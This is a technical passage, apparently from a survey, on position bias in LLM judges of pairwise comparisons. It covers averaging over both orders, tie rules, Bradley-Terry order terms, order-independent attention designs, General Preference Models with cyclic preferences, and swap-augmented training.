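The difference in strength can change the winner when the evaluator combines several judges. Suppose a second judge has no position bias and mildly prefers b, with log-odds of −0.4 for a, or a probability of 0.401. Averaging the judges' probabilities gives 0.488 for a, so b wins. Averaging their log-odds gives 0.05, so a wins narrowly. Probability averaging gives the more biased judge less influence, which the evaluator may or may not want.

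Averaging the probabilities from both orders also distorts comparisons among three or more responses. Suppose a judge's preferences come from scores of 2, 1 and 0, and its order part is 1.5 on every pair. After averaging and converting back to log-odds, each one-point gap becomes 0.62, but the two-point gap becomes 1.37 instead of the 1.25 needed for consistency. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so the cyclic remainder c is now about 0.04 in size, although the judge's own preferences have none. This can't produce a strict cycle, because every winner stays the same. Cai and colleagues show that the mismatch arises for almost any scores, but they add that averaging often acts roughly like shrinking all the scores by the same factor.

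When log-odds are averaged, one extreme probability can dominate the result. If a judge gives a response a 99.99% probability of being better in one order and 10% in the other, averaging the log-odds gives 97%, while averaging the probabilities gives 55%. Judges that reason before the verdict often give such extreme probabilities, and the difference between 99% and 99.99% probably doesn't mean much. If the software rounds a probability to 1, the log-odds are infinite and the average is unusable. An evaluator can cap the log-odds, but then the choice of cap affects the result.

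Both averages also need the judge's probabilities, which some providers don't expose.

### Ties and discarded pairs

When only the verdicts are available, the simplest rule is to accept a response as the winner if it wins in both orders and otherwise call the pair a tie. No response can then win just because of its position, as long as the verdicts are stable.

The drawback is that the rule discards every preference weaker than the order part. With o = 1.5, it declares a tie for any d between −1.5 and 1.5, even if the judge's debiased probability of preferring a is as high as 82%. A judge with o = 0.2 would give far fewer ties on the same pairs, so the number of ties depends on the judge's bias as well as on how close the responses are.

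Agreement between the orders doesn't prove a preference either. A judge that chose at random would pick the same response in both orders on half the pairs, and the rule would record a winner for each of them.

Wang and colleagues provide a comparison of this rule with averaging. In one setting, they took the judge's most likely verdict in each order and averaged the two, so that a conflict became a tie worth half a point. In the other, they averaged the judge's probabilities. They tested four judges on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and on 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. The accuracies below, in percent, are for judges that wrote a brief explanation and then picked a winner:

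| Judge | RewardBench, verdicts | RewardBench, probabilities | MT-Bench, verdicts | MT-Bench, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 80.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3 | 63.9 | 51.5 | 73.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 59.6 | 69.7 | 51.5 | 75.4 |

Averaging probabilities made little difference for GPT-4o, whose verdicts rarely change when the order is swapped, but it helped the smaller judges a great deal. An accuracy of 51.5% is about what a judge would get if its verdict changed on nearly every pair, earning half a point each time. The probabilities from Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B evidently contained a useful preference that didn't show in their verdicts because of position bias.

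That preference can also be wrong. On RewardBench's subset of difficult chat prompts, averaging probabilities lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 51.0% to 39.3% and Prometheus-2-7B's from 51.0% to 44.3%. Removing the order effect on these prompts exposed a preference for the worse response, which the ties had hidden. A tie is therefore safer when there is reason to doubt the judge's preferences on close pairs.

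Discarding pairs whose verdicts conflict between the two orders takes the same two calls per pair and loses more information. The discarded pairs are mostly close ones, which may be the comparisons a developer cares about most. The remaining labels are more consistent, which makes this method appealing for training data.

Discarding conflicts can also change a ranking. Suppose model A wins 40 comparisons against a baseline, loses 20 and has 40 conflicts, while model B wins 60, loses 32 and has 8 conflicts. A leads with 67% to 65% if the evaluator discards the conflicts, but B leads with 64% to 60% if each conflict counts as half a win.

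Discarding pairs whose verdicts conflict between orders also leaves gaps in any search for preference cycles, because checking a triple requires a verdict on all three of its pairs. If 70% of pairs remain and conflicts occur independently, only about 34% of triples are complete.

### Repeating only where the orders disagree

When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses, an evaluator can ask again. *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) starts from a procedure that runs each order 12 times and takes the majority of the 24 verdicts. To reduce the number of calls, the paper's adaptive version runs each order once and stops if the verdicts agree. Otherwise it runs both orders again, and repeats this until one response leads. If neither leads after 24 calls, it declares a tie.

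The tests used three unnamed language models on 1,449 pairs of search results and on four sets of preference data with between 654 and 1,003 pairs each. The method reportedly maintained accuracy while using 81% fewer calls on average than the fixed procedure. That is about 4.6 calls per pair instead of 24, but still more than twice the two calls needed to judge each order once.

The method relies on a pattern in their data. For nearly every pair, the judge gave the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the two orders. The exceptions were 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and data set. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that a verdict is stable when position bias and preference favor the same response and may waver when they conflict. In the notation used here, the log-odds of picking the first response are o + d in one order and o − d in the other, so one is further from zero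 unless o or d is zero.

If the judge samples its verdicts independently, the stopping rule removes the effect of order on each response's chance of winning. In each round, both calls pick a, both pick b, or they conflict. The ratio of the first two probabilities is e^f(a,b) × e^(−f(b,a)) = e^(2d), so the order part cancels. In the example, both calls pick a with probability 0.237 and both pick b with probability 0.087. The other 68% of rounds end in conflict and lead to another round. Response a therefore wins with probability 0.237 / (0.237 + 0.087) = 0.73, after an average of about six calls.

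This works only if the verdicts vary, which depends on the temperature. The calculation above assumes a temperature of 1. Vardasbi and colleagues used 0.1, which multiplies the log-odds by ten if the verdict is a single token with no reasoning before it. The example judge would then have log-odds of 20 and 10 for the first response, and it would pick a from the second slot about once in 22,000 calls. The 24 calls would almost certainly split 12 to 12, a tie. A judge with f(a,b) = 1.6 and f(b,a) = 0.1 would still pick a 27% of the time when b comes first, so a would soon take the lead. At a low temperature, repeats settle only those pairs on which preference and position bias are almost evenly matched. Pairs whose verdicts almost always flip with the order use the most calls and still end as ties.

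To limit this waste, Vardasbi and colleagues also prompt the judge for its confidence and use it to predict g, the gap between the two responses' shares of the votes. They fit the predictor on 10% of the pairs and cap the number of rounds at 12(1 − g) + 1. A predicted gap of 0.5 gives a cap of seven rounds, and a pair still tied at that point stays a tie. The cap raises the saving from 81% to 87% but slightly lowers accuracy.

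A verdict reached after ten rounds of conflict is much weaker evidence than one reached after the first round, so the evaluator should record both the winner and the number of rounds.

### What two orders cannot cancel

All these uses of both orders assume that position has the same effect on the first slot whichever of the two responses is in it. This effect, o, may differ from pair to pair.

Let p be the judge's preference for a apart from any order effect, e(a,b) the push towards the first slot when a leads, and e(b,a) the push when b leads. Then:

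f(a,b) = p + e(a,b)

f(b,a) = −p + e(b,a)

o = [e(a,b) + e(b,a)] / 2

d = p + [e(a,b) − e(b,a)] / 2

If the two pushes are equal, d = p; otherwise d also includes half their difference. Suppose the judge slightly prefers b, with p = −0.2, and the push is 2.2 when a comes first but 0.8 when b does. Then f(a,b) = −0.2 + 2.2 = 2.0 and f(b,a) = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, the same outputs as before. Averaging still gives d = 0.5 and a verdict for a, although the judge would favour b without the order effect.

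This could happen if, for example, a long, confident answer sets the standard for the answer after it and a short one doesn't. The long answer would then gain more from being placed first than the short one would, and after averaging, the result would look like a preference for long answers. More swaps of the same pair wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict exactly the same outputs in each order.

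One could object that p doesn't exist, because a judge that reads text in sequence never sees two responses without an order. On that view, d is the judge's preference by definition. This definition is reasonable, but it allows d to contain order effects, so anyone who uses d as evidence of the responses' quality needs to rule them out by other means. One simple test is to put the same text in both slots. The judge then has nothing to prefer, so f(a,a) is purely an order effect, and a large difference between f(a,a) and f(b,b) suggests that the order effect depends on the text. Human ratings of the pair are better evidence but cost more.

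### A Bradley-Terry model with an order term

A statistical model can estimate the bias from all the pairs together and subtract it. In the version of the Bradley-Terry model that goes back to Davidson and Beaver (1977), coming first multiplies an item's odds of winning by a constant, much as sports ratings allow for home advantage. Cai and colleagues write this in log-odds, with a score s for each item and one order term b per judge:

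log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + b if i comes first

log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j − b if i comes second

The example pair fits this with s_a − s_b = 0.5 and b = 1.5. The items in their data are chat models, so each score summarises a model's answers to many prompts.

The order-sensitive pairs give the size of the position bias, o. The probability that the first slot wins both calls, divided by the probability that the second slot does, is e^f(a,b) × e^f(b,a) = e^(2o), because this time the preference part cancels. So o is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of pairs where the first slot wins both calls to pairs where the second slot does. With 24 pairs of the first kind and 6 of the second, o = ½ ln(24/6) = 0.69.

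The order term can correct even verdicts from pairs that the judge saw only once. Cai and colleagues work out when this is possible. Going around a loop of comparisons, each step counts as +1 if it goes from the response in the first slot to the one in the second, and −1 otherwise. The data are enough to separate b from the scores if the comparisons link all the items and at least one loop has a nonzero sum. They aren't enough if every loop sums to zero. A pair judged in both orders is the shortest loop with a nonzero sum. Any three items compared with one another also suffice, because three steps of +1 or −1 can't sum to zero.

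It fails for a natural design in which every comparison pairs a new model with an old one and lists the new one first. Every loop then has equal numbers of pluses and minuses, so a bias towards the first slot cannot be distinguished from the new models being better.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, in both orders, on prompts from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, which all include human preferences. The fitted order terms differed in size and sign between judges and broadly tracked how often each judge contradicted itself. For the five most order-sensitive judges, the researchers then kept all the verdicts in one order but only 5% of those in the other. A pooled model that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting held-out human preferences, while the versions with an order term stayed stable. The researchers also added artificial judges that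 picked the first response 90% of the time regardless of content, and the order term accounted for their bias too.

Estimating b well takes a fair amount of data. In a simulation with four judges whose preferences varied from pair to pair more than the model allowed, the typical error in b was 0.37 with 400 verdicts in total and 0.11 with 12,800. Most of the true values of b were between 0.3 and 1.2 in absolute value.

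### BayesJudge and its estimates

*BayesJudge* adds a tie option and gives every pair its own preference strength θ instead of deriving it from scores. Each pair also has a parameter τ for how likely a tie is, and each judge has an order term β. If a comes first, the probabilities of a verdict for a, a tie and a verdict for b are proportional to:

e^(θ + β), e^τ, e^(−θ − β)

If b comes first, β changes sign. Dividing the first term by the third and taking the log gives the log-odds for a, which are 2θ + 2β when a comes first and 2θ − 2β when b does. So d = 2θ and o = 2β, and τ cancels. β has to be doubled before it is compared with the quantity Cai and colleagues call b.

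Each pair has its own preference parameter θ, so scoring it in one order can't separate preference from bias, and the judge has to score every pair in both orders. The advantage of separate parameters is that preferences don't have to follow a ranking and can be cyclic.

The published estimates come from 1,000 pairs of news summaries from the SummEval data set, with the judges at temperature 0. The data also include labels from eight human raters per pair, which help to estimate θ. The flip counts allow a rough check, since β should be a quarter of the logarithm of their ratio:

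| Judge | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | β from the counts | Published β | Order part (2β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.14 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | −1.67 | −2.35 | −4.70 |

The two methods agree well for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, the direction is beyond doubt, but a ratio based on a single first-slot flip is very imprecise. The published figure depends more on the statistical model's other assumptions. Taken literally, an order part of −4.70 means the judge would choose the second of two equally good summaries 99% of the time, excluding ties.

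The sizes of the β estimates warrant some caution. In the paper's synthetic test, the method estimated β at 1.40 for a judge built with β = 2.0. The paper treats this as a successful recovery, and the sign is right, but the estimate is 30% too low. One likely reason is that the method assumes from the start that β is probably near zero.

Including the order term raised the average log-likelihood per held-out comparison by 0.54 on the synthetic data and by 0.13 on SummEval. The SummEval gain means that the model assigned about 14% more probability to the observed labels.

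### Checking the order term

Both models assume that a judge has the same order part on every pair, but the evidence is against this for at least some judges. Vardasbi and colleagues found judges that favoured the earlier item on some pairs and the later one on others within the same data set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash looks similar in the table above. At temperature 0, a judge with a constant lean towards the second slot should never produce a first-slot flip, but 38 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 106 clear flips were first-slot flips. Small variations in the provider's system may explain a few of these, but probably not all.

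An evaluator who has the judge's probabilities can check whether the order term o is constant by computing it for each pair and looking at the spread. An evaluator who has only verdicts can compare the ratio of first-slot to second-slot flips across groups of pairs. If o is constant, the ratio should be about the same for close and lopsided pairs, for short and long answers, and for every subject. The difference between the two counts is a poor substitute because it shrinks on lopsided pairs, which flip less often. The direction score of Shi and colleagues has this problem when used for this check. Their finding that GPT-4's lean changed direction between two benchmarks is more informative, and it means that an order term fitted on one task may not suit another.

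Cai and colleagues tested how much harm a wrong assumption does by simulating judges whose order effect varied from pair to pair around its average, with a standard deviation of up to 1, while still fitting a single b. The typical error in b rose from 0.039 to 0.114, compared with 0.679 for a model that ignored order. The rank correlation between the estimated and true scores fell from 0.98 to 0.93. These results are reassuring, but the variation was random and unrelated to which response led, so it never entered the preference part. The simulation doesn't cover the harder case, in which one response gains more from leading than the other.

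Cai and colleagues drop ties, which removed between 6.6% and 11.1% of judgments depending on the benchmark. They acknowledge that ties can carry position information if they are more common in one order, but they reached the same qualitative conclusions when they counted each tie as half a win.

Their model also assumes that preferences come from scores, so it can attribute a real preference cycle to position bias. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, and picks the first response each time with log-odds of 1.0. The model fits this perfectly with b = 1 and three equal scores, attributing the whole cycle to position bias. But a judge with cyclic preferences and no position bias would produce the same data. Only the reversed orders can distinguish the two. If B came before A, the biased judge would pick B, while the judge with cyclic preferences would still pick A.

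## Building models whose output reverses when the responses are swapped

A developer can also build a model that is antisymmetric by design, so that its order part o is zero on every pair. Three constructions achieve this or come close. They differ in how much compute they take and in whether the model still processes the two responses together.

### Where the order gets in

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examine each component of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The feed-forward layers, the normalisation steps and the projections that prepare each token for attention treat a token the same way wherever it stands. Order can affect the model only through attention's position encoding and its causal mask, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones. Because of these, the model performs a different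 computation for each order of the responses.

The mask and the encoding may also favour opposite positions. Wang, Zhang and their co-authors gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and compared normal inference with a version in which the documents couldn't attend to one another. The results suggested that causal attention generally favours distant content and that rotary position encoding, the most common scheme, favours nearby content. This could help explain why some judges favour the first slot and others the second, but the authors present it as a hypothesis, and the experiment tested question answering rather than judging.

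Removing the position encoding isn't enough to make a decoder ignore the order of its input, because it can reconstruct that order from the causal mask alone. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites an earlier proof that this reconstruction is possible.

Shuffling the responses in the training data doesn't solve the problem either. If the better response comes first half the time, position no longer predicts the label, so training discourages an overall preference for one position. But the loss on each example depends on a single order, and no term compares f(a,b) with f(b,a). Although the best-fitting model would have no order effect given unlimited data, with real data the effect can average zero across pairs and still be large and positive on some and large and negative on others.

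### Running both orders and subtracting

The simplest construction wraps an ordinary joint-input model f in a subtraction:

g(a,b) = [f(a,b) − f(b,a)] / 2

The subtraction gives g, which is the preference part d. An evaluator can also get d by averaging log-odds at inference, but here the developer can train the model through the subtraction. The loss then compares g with the human label, and each training step adjusts f in both orders at once.

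Training through the subtraction helps with order effects that depend on the text, which averaging after training can't remove. It fits d directly to the labels, so it should reduce any of these effects that make d a worse predictor.

However, the loss does not penalize o, because o cancels. The underlying f could become more biased during training, and running it later in a single order to save compute might give worse verdicts than an ordinary judge would.

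The subtraction doesn't limit which antisymmetric preferences the model can represent, because the formula returns f unchanged when f is already antisymmetric. Cyclic preferences are therefore still possible, and the model still reads the responses side by side. However, every pair takes two passes through the model.

### Changing attention and positions

A developer can instead change the two mechanisms that make order matter. PINE, a method by Wang, Zhang and their co-authors, does this to an existing model without training. In every layer, it lets each response's tokens attend to all of the other response. Attention within a response stays causal, which preserves information about word order.

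PINE also replaces the position numbers. For a token in response a, it numbers the input as if b came first and a came last, and for a token in b it does the reverse. For each token after both responses, including those in the verdict, PINE computes how much attention each response would receive without any position encoding, averages this over the response's length, and places the response with the higher average nearer to the token.

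The proof that the order of the responses no longer matters goes layer by layer. The token representations entering the first layer don't depend on that order. If the representations entering a layer don't depend on it, those leaving the layer don't either, because PINE computes attention and the new positions from content alone.

One response is still nearer to the verdict than the other, but the content now determines which one. A bias towards nearby text could therefore become a bias towards whatever attracts attention. In a pilot experiment, Ziqi Wang and colleagues summed the attention over each response instead of averaging it, and the position bias turned into a length bias. They remedied this by averaging, but the result shows that a model can be exactly independent of order and still have a related bias.

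They report that PINE consistently added 8 to 10 percentage points on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct with PINE outperformed two versions of GPT-4. PINE requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with a judge available only through a provider's API.

Set-LLM makes larger changes and needs fine-tuning. It first removes the usual position encoding and the causal mask, which makes the model insensitive to word order. It then numbers the tokens of every option from the same starting point, so each option keeps its word order but none comes first. Finally, it stops tokens in one option from attending directly to tokens in another.

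Set-LLM gives the options the same position numbers, so it has to stop them from attending to each other directly. Information passes from one option to another only through the rest of the prompt, although the tokens of the answer attend to every option. Suppose one input says that Paris is great and London is awful, and another says the opposite. If the two statements in each input shared position numbers and all the tokens attended to one another, the model couldn't match each adjective to its city. PINE gives the responses separate positions, so it can let them attend to each other directly.

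Egressy and Stühmer tested five base models with up to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks, but not on pairwise judging. They report that Set-LLM matched or beat the ordinary models when the options were in random order. It did much better on a stricter measure that counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order tested. An order-independent model has an automatic advantage on this measure, because its strict accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy.

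The usual alternative is to run every order and take a vote. Set-LLM avoids many runs when there are five options, which would take 120, but two responses take only two, so an order-independent model at most halves the computation. The guarantee is also exact only in theory, because hardware rounds slightly differently when it adds numbers in a different order. Egressy and Stühmer therefore run their models at higher precision.

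Labels can still bias a pairwise judge that uses these methods, which guarantee the same output when two blocks of text change places. If the blocks begin with "Response A" and "Response B", each label moves with its text, and a verdict for A still refers to the same response. But the judge may favour the label A itself, and the guarantee doesn't cover giving that label to the other response. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbering from one of their data sets because it implies an order. A judge could avoid labels by computing a score from each response's own tokens, after they have attended to the other response, and subtracting one score from the other. Swapping the responses would leave each one's score unchanged, so the difference would reverse exactly, and the judge would need only one pass per pair.

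### One embedding per response

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues is antisymmetric without reading the responses together. A language model reads the prompt with one response and returns an embedding, which is a list of coordinates, where a reward model would return a single number. In the simplest version each response has two coordinates, x and y, and the log-odds that a beats b are:

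s(a,b) = x_a y_b − y_a x_b

Swapping the responses changes the sign:

s(b,a) = x_b y_a − y_b x_a = −(x_a y_b − y_a x_b) = −s(a,b)

In matrix notation, s(a,b) = v_aᵀ S v_b, where v_a and v_b are the embeddings and S has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Transposing S changes its sign, so S is skew-symmetric, and the same argument works for any skew-symmetric matrix. Skew-symmetry also makes s(a,a) = 0, so a response has exactly a 50% chance against itself.

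The full model uses several of these two-coordinate planes and adds up their scores. A small extra layer computes each plane's weight from the prompt, so different aspects of quality can matter for different prompts.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every embedding has the form (r, 1), so s(a,b) = r_a × 1 − 1 × r_b = r_a − r_b. These points all lie on a horizontal line above the origin. In a single plane, a beats b when the turn from a to b around the origin is anticlockwise and less than 180 degrees. A cycle needs points on all sides of the origin, so points on this line can't form one.

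Rock-paper-scissors fits easily if the three embeddings have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart:

| Move | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| Paper | −0.5 | −0.866 |

The scores are:

s(rock, scissors) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(scissors, paper) = (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(paper, rock) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Each winner has a 70% chance. Listing scissors before rock gives a score of −0.866, or a 30% chance for scissors, so the order part is zero on every pair and there is no position bias. Each move's average score against the others is also zero, so the preferences form a pure cycle.

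Zhang and colleagues normalise every embedding to length 1, as in this example. Without further scaling, no score could then exceed 1 and no probability could exceed 73%. They divide the scores by 0.1 during training, which turns 0.866 into 8.66 and 70% into more than 99.9%. (Umer and colleagues write the formula with the opposite sign, which only reverses the direction of the cycle around the circle.)

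With enough coordinates, the model can reproduce any antisymmetric table of scores. For n responses, Zhang and colleagues' proof uses n planes (2n coordinates). In the notation here, the x coordinates of response i are half of its row in the table, and its y coordinates are 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. The formula then gives half the entry for (i, j) minus half the entry for (j, i), which equals the full entry for (i, j) because the two entries are opposites. In effect, each embedding stores the response's scores against all the others, so the theorem doesn't show that the two to eight coordinates of the trained models are enough.

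Embeddings are much cheaper than joint reading when there are many responses:

| Construction | Model passes for K responses | Passes for K = 20 | Reads the responses together | Can represent cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | K | 20 | no | no |
| General Preference Model | K | 20 | no | yes |
| Order-independent attention | K(K − 1)/2 | 190 | yes | yes |
| Joint-input model, both orders subtracted | K(K − 1) | 380 | yes | yes |

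The General Preference Model still has to compute 190 scores from its 20 embeddings, but each score takes only a few multiplications. The drawback is that it computes each embedding from one response alone. If two solutions to a maths problem differ in one step, a joint-input model can find that step and check it, whereas an embedding model has to detect the error, or its absence, in each solution separately. How much this reduces accuracy is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues' RewardBench comparison includes only Bradley-Terry models and their own.

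### How well the General Preference Model works

Zhang and colleagues trained General Preference Models and Bradley-Terry models on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. With Gemma-2B-it as the base model, the General Preference Model averaged 82.29% with six embedding coordinates, against 74.85% for Bradley-Terry. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it averaged 91.90% with eight coordinates, against 90.56%. Both General Preference Model scores are the best of four embedding sizes, selected using the same RewardBench results.

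Huang and colleagues later trained the same kinds of model from scratch. The averages for the embedding sizes that both groups tested are, in percent:

| Base model | Trained by | Bradley-Terry | Two coordinates | Four coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 |
| Gemma-2B-it | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 |
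| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.08 |

The General Preference Model scored about the same in both studies, but on the small Gemma model, Huang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry baseline scored almost five points higher than the original one. The General Preference Model's largest lead at these sizes therefore fell from 5.6 points to 1.2. Most of its original lead on Gemma seems to have come from a weak baseline.

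Even the remaining lead is not evidence that representing cycles helps, because RewardBench tests separate labelled pairs, and a model with one score per response could in principle get every pair right. The embeddings may instead be easier to train, or may benefit from the extra layer that reads the prompt.

To test cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four data sets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The General Preference Model got 100% of the preferences right on all four. Bradley-Terry models got 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%, which Zhang and colleagues liken to random guessing.

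That comparison is too harsh for most of the data sets. Any ranking of three responses matches at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so a Bradley-Terry model can score at most 67%. Three of the four results are fairly close to that limit.

The 100% accuracy is also limited evidence. The data sets contain only 216 to 363 instances, and the models trained on them for 50 epochs. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same data sets, though with different comparison pairs. The result is a useful check that the model can represent cycles when the labels contain them, but it doesn't show that the model would find cycles in ordinary preference data.

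The cycles are also artificial. The researchers looked for sets of three responses in which, for example, A is rated higher than B for honesty and B is rated higher than C for helpfulness, then chose a criterion on which C beats A. They labelled each pair by whichever criterion produced the cycle. An annotator who applied one rule to every pair, such as adding up the four ratings, would produce no cycle on the same responses.

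An appendix gives two examples that are meant to show cycles without a change of criterion. But in the explanations, the preferences come from different evaluators with different priorities, and the printed ratings don't produce a cycle under a fixed rule. In the first example, the ratings add up to 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C. C also beats both A and B when counting the criteria won, so neither rule produces a cycle. These data sets can't show whether real preferences contain cycles.

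The model also had mixed results as a training signal. In the third round of one method, policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter version wrote answers averaging 3,249 tokens, against 1,969 with Bradley-Terry. Their MT-Bench score fell to 7.54, from 8.03 for the model they started from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may reward more comprehensive answers, but a lower score with much longer answers looks more like over-optimisation.

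### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A single plane can't always represent a response that beats all the others. Suppose a fourth option should beat rock, paper and scissors. The three embeddings add up to zero, so wherever we place the fourth option, its scores against them also add up to zero and can't all be positive.

Adding a second plane solves the problem. The cycle stays in the first plane, where the new option is at (0, 0). In the second plane, the three moves share one point, and the new option has a point that beats theirs.

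Huang and colleagues go further and claim that, for any fixed number of planes, some cycle prevents any response from beating all of its members. The example in their proof doesn't quite establish this, because it repeats the same circle in every plane. Longer embeddings could produce the same scores in one plane, leaving the others free. The claim does hold if the model has to reproduce the scores exactly. For example, five responses can be arranged in a circle so that each beats two others and loses to two, all by the same margin, with the same pattern at every position. Reproducing their table of scores requires all four coordinates of a two-plane model, and the five embeddings have to add up to zero, so again no response can beat them all.

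Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, published in 2026, avoids this by adding a Bradley-Terry score to the embedding score:

s(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) + v_aᵀ S v_b

Both parts change sign when a and b are swapped, so their sum does too. A response with a high enough r is dominant regardless of the cyclic part.

Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one dominant response and a cycle among three others, again built by switching the criterion. The models first learned to identify the dominant response, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, as expected from getting its three comparisons right and guessing the other three. The hybrid and the four-coordinate General Preference Model then learned the cycle, but the two-coordinate version did not. The hybrid finished the first stage faster than the four-coordinate model and ended with higher accuracy.

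On real preference data the gains are small. Most tasks in RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, require a model to pick the best of four responses. The best hybrid averaged 57.63% with Gemma-2B-it, against 56.40% for the best baseline, and 70.95% against 70.10% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing one design feature at a time changed the average by up to 1.1 points. When the cyclic part had four coordinates, three of the six removals improved the average. So leads of about one point are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

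Huang and colleagues also stress the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers. With Llama, it scored 74.51% on these questions, compared with 73.53% for the best baselines. These percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, in which case the hybrid's lead would be one question.

The two parts of the trained model don't fully separate ranking from cycles. The embedding part is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average zero. Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in one of their models, which is far from zero for vectors of length 1, and they acknowledge that this part may contain some of the ranking. A safer way to measure how cyclic such a model's preferences are is to compute its total scores on a set of responses and use least squares to split them into ranking and cyclic parts.

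They also varied the weight of each part when training a policy. Their preferred schedule multiplies the ranking part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t in round t. With λ = 1, the cyclic part's weight rises from 0 in the first round to 0.42 in the third and last, while the ranking part's weight falls from 2 to 1.58. In one set of runs, this schedule gave a length-controlled win rate of 41.90% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.62% for equal weights and 38.66% for favouring the cyclic part (λ = −1). These modest differences favour relying mainly on the ranking part.

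The training method of Umer and colleagues instead divides the preference by the planes of the General Preference Model. They describe their three planes as roughly matching trade-offs such as helpfulness against verbosity and factual accuracy against fluency. Each plane can contain both a ranking and a cycle, so this division doesn't isolate the cyclic part.

### Why self-play needs antisymmetry

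These models often score the responses when a policy trains against itself. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and each response's reward depends on how it compares with the others. Umer and colleagues, for example, average a response's scores against the rest of the group. In rock-paper-scissors, if a group contains one of each move, every average is zero and no move becomes more likely. If it contains two rocks, one paper and one scissors, paper has the highest average and becomes more likely. Self-play can therefore push the policy towards a balanced mix.

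The theory behind this treats training as a constant-sum game like that of Munos and colleagues, so it assumes antisymmetry. A policy therefore scores exactly one half against itself. When both responses come from the same policy, the orders (a, b) and (b, a) are equally likely, and the first response's chances of winning in the two orders average one half.

A joint-input judge with position bias breaks this rule. With o = 1.5 and equally good responses, a policy beats an identical copy of itself 82% of the time when its response comes first. No policy can then meet the definition of a Nash equilibrium, because even an equally good rival would win more than half the time when its response comes first.

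Zhang et al. and Huang et al. both prove that the average of the policies over T rounds approaches an equilibrium, with error proportional to 1/√T. Both proofs use the fact that a policy scores one half against itself, so neither applies directly to a judge with position bias.

The value 1/2 also appears in the training rule of SPPO, a self-play method that Huang and colleagues build on. The rule sets a target change in the log-probability of each response, equal to η × (win rate − 1/2), where η is the learning rate. If the response being rewarded always comes first in the judge's input, the average win rate could be 82%, making the average target an increase of 0.32η. No policy can meet that target. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the average change in log-probability over the policy's own responses can't be positive.

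Subtracting the group's average reward, as Umer and colleagues do, would cancel an order effect that is the same for every pair, but not one that depends on the text. For example, if long answers gained more than short ones from coming first, the policy would learn to write longer answers. Randomising the slots restores the one-half average, but part of a text-dependent order effect remains in d and still affects the reward.

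## Training judges to give the same verdict in both orders

A developer can also keep an ordinary joint-input model and train it to depend less on the order of the responses. The trained judge needs only one call per pair, but its verdict may still change when the responses are swapped.

Studies of this kind usually report position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the better response in both orders. If the judge never declares a tie, it is right on each pair in both orders, in neither, or in exactly one. Pairs of the last kind are order-sensitive, and a single call in a random order gets them right half the time. The accuracy of single calls is therefore the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders plus half the order-sensitive share. Readers can use this to check whether training made a judge more accurate or only more consistent.

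### Shuffled and duplicated training pairs

The simplest method is to shuffle the order of the two responses in each pair, as Xu, Liu and colleagues did when training Rubric-ARM, but the model then sees each pair in only one order.

The next step is to include every pair in the training data twice, once in each order. PandaLM and JudgeLM, both from 2023, were two of the first openly released judge models, and developers still follow JudgeLM's version of this method, called swap augmentation. For example, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) keep both orders of every pair they generate in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*.

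In supervised training, duplication puts pressure on the order part of each training pair. If a is the better response, the usual loss over the two orders is:

−log σ(d + o) − log σ(d − o)

For any fixed d, the total loss over both orders is smallest when o = 0. The judge with o = 1.5 and d = 0.5 has a loss of 0.13 when a comes first and 1.31 when b does, for a total of 1.44. With the same d and o = 0, the total would be 0.95. The loss penalizes order dependence only on the training pairs, so the judge may still depend on order when it sees new ones.

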